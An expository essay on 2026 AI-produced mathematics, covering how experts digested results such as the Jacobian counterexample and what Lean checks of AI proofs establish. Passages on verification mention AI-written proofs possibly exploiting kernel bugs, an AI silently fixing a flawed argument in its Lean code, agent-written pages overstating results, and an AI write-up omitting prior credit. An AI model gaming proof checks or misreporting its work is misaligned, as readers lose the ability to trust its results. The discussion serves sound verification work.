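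Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works on automated theorem proving, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". He measures the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here he thinks a few hints would help a lot: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, then let the degree grow while the primes stay small. He guesses that an expert would have needed quite a few more to reach Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, about how many different distances a set of points must have. The unit distance conjecture had resisted Guth and Katz's methods, so he had expected a proof of it to require a further major idea. He at first misheard that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it.

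Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, asked whether we now understand this area of geometry better, and answered "a moderated yes". Number theory turns out to be more useful for such problems than people suspected. But the disproof introduces no new geometric tools, whereas a proof would probably have required some.

The idea has still spread. Cosmin Pohoata named it "vertical amplification", in contrast to the "horizontal" kind that adds more primes. In *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* (2026), Bloom explains it together with a counterexample to a conjecture that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) applies high-degree number fields to a problem about keeping points and lines apart. Sawin has explained why the obvious extensions to three dimensions, and to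 counting how many different distances a set of points must have, face serious obstacles.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. If the determinant isn't zero there, the map is reversible nearby, so two inputs close to that point never give the same output. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller, was that a constant non-zero determinant makes the whole map reversible.

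The counterexample that Levent Alpöge announced takes $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
F_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
F_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

Checking it takes two calculations. The first is to work out the determinant, which simplifies to $-2$ for every $x$, $y$ and $z$. This is tedious by hand, but any computer algebra program does it at once. The second is to show that the map sends different inputs to the same output. It takes $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, as we can read off directly. For the input $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, both $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ equal $-\tfrac12$, so

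$$\begin{aligned}
F_1&=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,\\
F_2&=-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0,\\
F_3&=2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0.
\end{aligned}$$

A third input, $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, gives the same result. An inverse would have to send that result back to all three inputs, which no function can do, so the conjecture is false. Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that someone had checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and also confirmed that the conjecture fails in every higher dimension, since we can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged.

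None of this explains why such a map exists. Multiplied out, the determinant could have had more than a thousand terms involving $x$, $y$ and $z$, and they all cancel, even though a map of this degree has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), also on What's new, that in this form the construction looks like "a massive miracle". Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They could explain which combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in the formula, but not their coefficients.

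An explanation came within days, and Tao's version uses little more than school algebra. Multiplying a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic $Q$ gives a cubic. The cubic $(s-1)(s-2)(s-3)$ doesn't determine $L$, because any of its three factors could be $L$, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same cubic. (Tao fixes the scale, so doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ doesn't give another pair.) If we know that $L$ was $s-1$ and the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move only a little, and the root still close to 1 must belong to the new $L$. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each pair, provided that $L$ and $Q$ share no root, but three-to-one overall. According to the Jacobian conjecture, this combination was impossible for polynomial maps with the same number of inputs and outputs.

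To turn this into a counterexample, Tao restricts the cubics to a well-chosen three-dimensional family and shows that the pairs that produce them can be labelled by three ordinary coordinates. The result is essentially Alpöge's map. This explains most of what seemed miraculous about the map, but Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why the labelling works, though he can verify it by calculation.

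David Speyer found another way to get the same map, using the tangent lines of a curve, and Gao (2026) develops it further in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. From a point outside a parabola we can draw two tangents, which merge as the point reaches the parabola. A map built from tangents is therefore many-to-one, but its determinant is zero where they merge. Speyer's construction cancels this zero with a change of coordinates that moves the merging to infinity. The conjecture fails because a constant determinant stops two inputs from merging but doesn't stop one of them from going to infinity.

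Arno van den Essen has worked on the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985 and wrote the standard book on it, but it was not at all clear to him how Alpöge had found the map. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, starts from a remark by his former student Stefan Maubach about the map's third component, $F_3$, which factorises as $x(2-3xy-x^2z)$. A component of a polynomial map with a polynomial inverse never factorises like this, so $F_3$ alone shows that Alpöge's map has no such inverse. Van den Essen then looked for a map with a similar third component, made the simplest choice at each step, and arrived at Alpöge's map in slightly different coordinates. He used only mathematics that an undergraduate would know. But he already knew that a counterexample existed, and at first sight he would have thought one of his own starting points too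 much to hope for.

A day after the announcement, Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples. Gao added new ones in four and five dimensions and proved that several of them are not just three-dimensional examples with extra coordinates. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open (*Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps*, 2026).

### How the three cases score

The table applies the five signs of understanding from the previous section to what people could do with each result by the end of November 2026.

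| Sign | Erdős 1196 | Unit distance | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the key idea | Yes. A walk down through divisors meets a primitive set at most once. | Yes. Keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow. | Yes, after a few days. A map can be reversible near every point and still lose inputs to infinity. |
| Saying where the proof uses each assumption | Yes. The flow argument uses primitivity in one place. | Yes. The towers are there to control the failure of unique factorisation. | Mostly. One step still rests on calculation alone. |
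| Simplifying it | Yes, within two days | Yes. One prime replaces many. | Yes. Van den Essen rebuilt it with elementary algebra. |
| Adapting it | Yes, to several other conjectures | Yes, to other problems in geometry and arithmetic | Yes, in every dimension above two |
| Teaching it | Little evidence yet | Some evidence | Little evidence yet |

Experts have written good explanations of all three results, but the way to test whether readers learned from them is to see what those readers can then do. The best evidence comes from the unit distance problem, where a non-specialist in algebraic number theory was able to work with Sawin's criterion in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*. However, the work was a search for good values to put into a formula, which someone could do without understanding why the formula holds.

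On 20 July, the day after the announcement, people were already certain of the result and had a complete formula, but hardly anyone could yet have ticked the first two rows of the Jacobian column.

### Why these proofs were instructive

Shortness makes a result easier to examine but doesn't make it instructive. Victor Wang, writing with Alon and colleagues, thinks people might have been less willing to spend time checking the final unit distance argument if it had been even a bit longer. But the Jacobian counterexample, which fits in three lines, explained nothing at first.

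The tools were also familiar, so readers could concentrate on the one new step in each proof. Markov chains are standard in probability, and Wang says that a student one or two semesters into graduate algebraic number theory has the background for the unit distance proof. Within weeks both new steps had names ("von Mangoldt chain" and "vertical amplification"), which made it easier to ask where else the ideas might work. Speyer's term "tangent sweep" also helped in this way with the Jacobian result, although people had to find the idea there before they could name it.

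Learning from these proofs depended on experts who were willing to work through them. They had good reason to, because the problems were well known and the answers were surprising. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof for OpenAI, thinks well-known problems rarely have short, clever solutions, so the three cases are probably not typical.

In August Alpöge announced another result obtained with Claude. It settles a question from 1947 by showing that a six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that we can cover it with patches labelled by complex numbers so that the labels fit together smoothly. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called the nearly 100-page paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, and Alpöge accepted the criticism. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Abouzaid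 said that this made people confident of the result, but that the effort to digest the proof had only just begun. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had by then written a note that streamlined the argument, and he expected the construction to lead to others. So a long, badly written proof can become instructive too, but somebody has to do much more work first.

### Did the understanding come from the AI?

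One response to these cases is that people did all the explaining. According to *21st Century Mathematics*, an AI proof on its own is "very close to useless for the human race", and becomes valuable only when mathematicians check it, work out the intuition and find something simpler. A good deal of evidence supports this. Bloom emphasises how much people improved the unit distance proof. People also supplied the downward walk behind the new proof of Lichtman's theorem, and wrote the final versions of all the proofs in that paper. Melanie Matchett Wood, another contributor to the paper by Alon and colleagues, points out that the AI did not credit closely related earlier work in its write-up, so readers had to trace the ideas' origins themselves.

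The reply is that people can only draw out an idea that is already in the AI's output. Sawin changed nearly every step of the unit distance proof but says his basic strategy is the same as OpenAI's. The idea also appears in the reasoning the model wrote out while it worked, which includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." Arul Shankar, who read this reasoning, says the model ran quickly through many approaches and became quite methodical once it reached the crucial one. The method for problem 1196 also came from the model's output.

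The reply seems right for the two Erdős problems. Sawin made the argument clearer by reducing many primes to one, but the idea was still the model's. Wood believes the experts who wrote about the unit distance proof could have found a counterexample themselves with similar effort. But she adds that without the AI's claim, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

The Jacobian result fits the other view better. The announcement gave a map but no reason for it, and Speyer, Tao and others supplied the reason. Claude may have used a similar idea to find the map, but the announcement did not show it. Still, "useless" is too strong, because the formula ended 87 years of attempts to prove a statement that is false in general, and it gave van den Essen the factorised component from which he started.

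AI systems now also take part in the rewriting, so it is getting harder to separate the AI's text from the human rewriting. Several of the explanatory remarks in the paper on problem 1196 began as suggestions from GPT, though the authors discarded other suggestions. People using Anthropic's model Mythos found a unit distance construction that is weaker than OpenAI's but needs less number theory, and Tao uses it as an intermediate step between Erdős's grid and the full result. Gao credits Claude with help in the proofs and the writing, but not with the main idea. In the paper on the minimal distance problem, a person had the idea of trying high-degree number fields, but the acknowledgments credit GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive step that made the result as strong as possible.

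## What does a computer check of an AI proof establish?

Experts read the three results in the previous section and judged them for themselves. Nobody has yet done that for most of the AI results of 2026, and the usual reason to believe them is a report that Lean has checked the proof. Some people treat such a report as a guarantee. Others reply that Lean's kernel had a serious bug in July 2026 and that AI systems look for shortcuts, so the report tells us little. Kevin Buzzard rejects both views in the Xena post on Lean checks. He thinks that Lean code is valuable evidence once someone has answered four questions about it:

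1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean.

### Does the statement match the theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor proved in the 1990s, holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $x^n+y^n=z^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance. With different letters, it is:

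```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The second line means "for all natural numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $n$, if $n$ is at least 3, then $x^n+y^n$ is not equal to $z^n$". But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. We can repair it by adding the condition that $x$ and $y$ are positive.

Lean compiles the faulty version because these lines only define a statement and don't try to prove it. Lean would reject any attempted proof, so people would notice the mistake fairly soon. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with a Lean proof of $2+2=5$. The statement is about a number system that contains only one number, so "4" and "5" name the same number and the equation is true. Lean's kernel and an independent checker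 both correctly accept the proof. The only way to find the trick is to read the statement closely enough to see which numbers it is about.

Anyone who knows some Lean can read the Fermat statement in a minute, but some statements are far longer. Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous claim in algebraic geometry. When Buzzard wrote his post, a proposed Lean version relied on more than 10,000 lines of extra code just to state the conjecture.

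The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom announced in October 2026 has the same problem. The theorem's statement takes only a few lines, but the file that contains it imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. About 5,600 of those lines define the groups in the classification, including most of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. An error in these definitions could turn the statement into a different theorem. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

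He thinks that by far the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a faulty definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the real group would be missing from a list that is supposed to be complete, so the statement would be false and no proof would compile. However, this reasoning only rules out mistakes that leave groups off the list. A definition loose enough to cover groups it shouldn't would make the statement easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake, and people still have to read the 5,600 lines.

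### Does the code compile?

To compile a proof, Lean reads the code, fills in the steps that the code leaves to routines such as `ring`, and passes the result to the kernel. A short file usually compiles in seconds. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI agents wrote in 11 days, has 13.4 million lines. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people some 20 years of combined work.

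Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a program can't damage the rest of the computer, but his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. He reports in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

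Anyone may check this proof, but few people have the equipment. Most people have to rely on Buzzard's report of his own check, which he ran on a machine Anthropic lent him. This is a small worry, because the code is public and any university with a large computer can repeat the check.

Whether code compiles also depends on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI agents used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the latest release, although nobody had changed them. The agents repaired both without altering any statement. Such failures aren't evidence against the mathematics, but they mean that a claim to have checked a proof should name the Lean version.

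### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

Code can compile without proving anything. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets people leave a gap in a proof to fill later. A file with a `sorry` still compiles, though Lean prints a warning. Lean also has a setting that turns off the kernel's check.

A less obvious problem is that a proof can rely on extra axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice, which mathematicians have accepted for about a century. But anyone can declare another, even that $2+2=5$. A proof that uses an added axiom shows only that the theorem is true if the axiom is, so if the axiom is false, the proof establishes nothing about the theorem. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on and also reveals any `sorry`.

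The command that lists a proof's axioms exposes the bogus argument in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Researchers at Trail of Bits, a computer security company, found a fault in how Lean handled memory. They used it together with `native_decide`, which runs a compiled program and accepts the answer without having the kernel check the individual steps. Lean displayed the theorem as proved, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry because the proof also relied on Lean's compiler. The developers fixed the memory fault within about three hours of the report.

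An extra axiom isn't always a sign of cheating. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, can imagine a reasonable proof that assumes one important earlier result because formalising it would be too hard. But he thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. As a precaution, it groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with the malicious ones. This doesn't imply that language models intend to deceive. For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator.

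Lean's *Comparator* works with two files. A person writes the first, which states the theorem without a proof, and lists the axioms the proof may use. The second contains the AI's proof. Comparator checks that the theorem in the second file is exactly the one in the first, that the proof uses only the listed axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. It does this in a sandbox, so the AI's code can't interfere with the check.

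This greatly reduces how much people have to read. Buzzard ran Comparator on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it passed. To be sure the theorem was the right one, he needed to read only its short statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it, not the other 13.4 million lines. For the classification of finite simple groups, he would also have had to read the 5,600 lines of definitions.

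### Could the kernel be wrong?

Everything so far depends on the kernel rejecting false steps. It could accept one if the logic behind Lean contained a contradiction, or if the kernel did not follow that logic correctly.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defends the logic behind Lean. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture and then led the project to formalise his proof. He says he values mathematics most for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability", and he begins his defence with the paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901. Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Set theory avoids such contradictions through axioms that don't allow anyone to form this set. Type theory, on which Lean is based, avoids them by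 giving every object a type, which makes Russell's definition ungrammatical.

Most mathematicians are used to set theory, and Hales reassures them with a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that standard set theory can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of this type theory can be translated back into set theory with added axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore produce one in this slightly stronger set theory, and specialists have studied the added axioms for decades without finding any. So Lean's logic is about as safe as the foundations mathematicians already rely on, though nobody can prove those foundations consistent without assuming something at least as strong.

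This argument doesn't protect against programming errors, and in July 2026 Lean had a serious one, which came to light through a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with the help of AI, that appeared to refute the conjecture. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

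De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new types of object by listing the ways to build them. Before checking certain complicated definitions, the kernel translates them into a simpler form. If part of a definition was mentioned but never used, it disappeared in the translation, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put nonsense there and use it to prove `False`, a statement that stands for a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could then prove any statement, including that the Collatz conjecture is false.

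Nobody could have triggered this by accident in an ordinary proof, because Lean checks such definitions before they reach the kernel. The proof had to bypass that check with code that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. The developers wrote a fix within an hour and released a new version the same day. But according to Lean's 2026 release notes, the trick worked even with Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest.

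### Independent and verified checkers

The standard protection against such bugs is a second checker, written separately, since two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Lean's main second checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. Nanoda also accepted Kumar's file. It did check the part that the official kernel missed, but an unrelated bug made it accept the kind of nonsense the file contained. Nanoda's developers had fixed this bug a week earlier, but Kumar had used an older version. He thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

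In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) takes this as a sign that independent checkers are not worth the trouble. Paulson created the proof assistant Isabelle, which doesn't normally store complete proofs for other programs to check. He compares using an independent checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

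Two days later, de Moura published evidence that partly answers him. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. The up-to-date version of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz file. Paulson could fairly reply that these were bugs found in a deliberate search, not false theorems that someone had believed. Still, the search shows that the two programs mostly have different bugs, which is what makes a second checker useful. The second checker has to be designed separately, though, because copied code can carry the same bugs. Another checker, lean4lean, shared a bug with the official kernel because its author had copied the relevant part.

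A checker that has itself been proved reliable gives better protection. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, set out to build one after the July bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes his first attempt, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. The program that followed, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it does. De Moura credits Claude with writing both the program and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

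The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a system of sets in which all of them hold. A contradiction can't hold in any system of sets, so con-leche will never accept a proof of `False`. This rules out the kind of programming mistake that Kumar's file exploited. Con-leche is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

Three assumptions remain. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. It also relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. A bug there could in principle have let a mistake through, although the proof would have had to trigger the bug, by accident or by design. Finally, running con-leche relies on Lean's compiler, which might translate it into faulty machine code. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to produce a Rust version, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same method. A fault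 in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to appear in Rust's as well. People used con-leche on the Riemann proof soon after its release.

A mistake in the statement seems much more likely than an AI finding a bug in a checker and using it to fake a proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to fake a proof this way in Lean unless someone had asked it to. A fake would also now have to get past several checkers with different designs, at least two of which have been proved consistent. When Artificial Wasteland's agents reviewed 26 files, six kernels accepted every file, but 13 sentences on the website had overstated what the files proved. This was one small website's review of itself, but the result fits Buzzard's emphasis on reading the statement.

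The size of formal proofs may become a bigger problem than bugs. De Moura mentions one proof with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers can't handle code on that scale. Some of these proposals come from plans to formalise all of mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support doing so only if people do it carefully.

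### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how much work the four questions can leave for readers. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The model therefore made progress on fewer than one problem in ten. Here are the main figures:

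| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 372 | Problems on which it reported a solution or progress |
| 722 | Manuscripts about those problems |
| 3 | Manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day |
| About 45% | Share of the manuscripts that came with some Lean code |
| 290 | Theorems that came with Lean code |
| About 38 | Theorems among the 290 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result |

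The 45% and the 290 come from the same Xena post but don't quite match, since 45% of 722 is about 325. The 45% counts papers and the 290 counts theorems, and several papers can deal with one problem. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science under 40 "families" of results, and marks Lean code by family. So two papers can probably share the code for one theorem, which would make the paper count larger than the theorem count. Both figures are approximate, and neither is the number of results that Lean has confirmed.

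For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the answer to Buzzard's first question is no. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement, but it isn't the full conjecture. OpenAI had said only that some Lean code went with the paper, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalisations. But a reader who knew there was Lean code could easily have assumed that it covered the main result.

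By mid-November, nobody had systematically checked the rest on the other questions, although Buzzard had no reason to think any of them would fail.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved* (2026) explains that a sign error led to the three withdrawals. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper's construction. None of the three had a formal proof, which would have exposed the error. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The withdrawals reflect only the errors found within a day, so they don't show how many papers were wrong, and those without formal proofs still need referees.

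### Is the written proof right too?

Even a paper whose main theorem has passed every test can contain a bad proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example. Let $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$. The theorem is that $p(x)\ge 0$ whenever $x\ge -1$, and the written proof relies on the factorisation

$$p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2 .$$

This factorisation is wrong, because at $x=0$ the right-hand side is $-1$ but $p(0)=1$. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the code compiled. The theorem is therefore true, but Lean checked a corrected version of the written proof, which still contains the error.

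Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the function it starts from. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs $m+5$, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they don't say that the paper's version of the lemma is wrong. They argue that the code doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

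They also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. People and programs can still translate a particular paper correctly, and someone can compare the two versions line by line. The examples are more worrying in practice than the theorem, because readers learn from the prose. If the prose contains a mistake that the AI silently corrected in the Lean code, readers can be certain of a true theorem but believe a false reason for it.

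### Importance, originality and explanation

When a proof passes all four tests, we know that the stated theorem follows from Lean's axioms, with only a very small chance of error. This doesn't show that the theorem is worth knowing, since the kernel accepts a proof of $2+2=4$ in the same way as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel also doesn't compare a proof with earlier work, so its check doesn't show whether the idea was new or whether the AI credited the people who had it first.

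Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of how much passing a computer check adds, because mathematicians already believed the theorem. In Buzzard's view, the formalisation "tells us essentially nothing" about the mathematics. He had been 99.9% sure the proof was right, and says most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the Lean code faithfully follows the early literature on the proof, mainly a 1995 survey, and adds no new ideas.

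He was still excited about it, because it showed what AI systems could now formalise. In his own field, some papers assume results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down in full. If machines formalise those papers, mathematicians will find out exactly what each proof assumes and which arguments have gaps. This could help them understand the subject, since knowing where a proof uses each assumption is one sign of understanding it. But they would still have to work out why the assumptions are needed.

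Buzzard had a grant to formalise a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he didn't think Anthropic had made the project pointless. He had also promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a document that lets people explore the proof, which he guessed the company was unlikely to do. A passing check can't replace that document, because a proof can pass without explaining why the theorem is true. Lean would accept both the induction proof and the pairing proof of the formula for $1+2+\dots+n$, and its output wouldn't show which one explains where the formula comes from.

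## Can we know a theorem from a proof that nobody has read?

Number theorists had understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades before Anthropic formalised it. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first. Within a day mathematicians were certain that the hypothesis is true, but nobody could explain why it is true. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about what kind of knowledge such a proof gives and whether it should count as a proof.

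### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Leonhard Euler studied in the 1730s. It has two forms, a sum over all whole numbers and a product over all primes:

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-2^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-3^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-5^{-s}}\times\cdots$$

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains why they agree. The factor for the prime 2 accounts for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying the two gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once, and the factors for the other primes supply the rest.

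The sum is finite only when $s$ is greater than 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to every complex number $s$ except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros lie on the vertical line of complex numbers with real part $\tfrac12$.

To see what the zeros have to do with primes, count each power of a prime $p$ up to $x$ with weight $\ln p$, and call the total $\psi(x)$. Up to 10 there are three powers of 2 (2, 4 and 8), two powers of 3, and the primes 5 and 7, so $\psi(10)=3\ln2+2\ln3+\ln5+\ln7\approx7.83$. In general

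$$\psi(x)=x-\sum_{\rho}\frac{x^{\rho}}{\rho}+\text{small terms},$$

where $\rho$ runs over the non-trivial zeros. Each zero adds a wave to the count, and the height of the wave grows like $x$ raised to the real part of the zero. If every real part is $\tfrac12$, every wave grows like $\sqrt x$. Any zeros off the line would come in pairs on either side of it, with real parts such as 0.4 and 0.6. At $x=10^{20}$, the zero at 0.6 would make a wave about a hundred times as high as a similar zero on the line.

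### The release of 20 November

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the short note in which Levent Alpöge announced the proof. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and found the right situation in which to try it. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet $L$-functions, which are used to study the primes in a sequence such as 1, 5, 9, 13, just as the zeta function is used to study all primes.

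The 17 million lines of Lean came without a paper explaining them. In the note, Alpöge said it would be inappropriate to post the written version and jokingly gave its length as over 250,000 pages, a figure many people repeated. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the joke a few days later and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also said that he had let the text grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary, so even the smaller figure is a poor guide to how much argument the theorem needs.

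### What the checkers established

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the results of his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules (files) compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel rechecked every module and rejected nothing. The independent checker nanoda accepted the complete proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche, the checker with its own proof of consistency, did so in just over three.

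The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could neither accept nor reject the proof, because they couldn't handle one kind of definition it contains. A newer version of con-leche could handle it. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped at five modules until Sutherland allowed it more steps. These problems came from limits of the programs, and none of the programs had found a false step.

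Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Readers who distrust Claude can repeat them instead of relying on his page, because he posted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, with instructions for checking it. Con-leche can check the file in less than four minutes on a large machine, using about 50 gigabytes of memory. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day and noted that people who had compiled it themselves had obtained the same export. The export contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the Lean files could have interfered with the checkers.

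People also had to confirm that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib defines the hypothesis in two lines: for every complex number $s$, if $\zeta(s)=0$ and $s$ is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac12$. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through this clause by clause. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about $-0.977$ there. David Loeffler's first version of the definition did not exclude $s=1$, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the artificial value had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value is not 0, the condition makes no difference, but the episode shows how closely people had read the definition before anyone had a proof.

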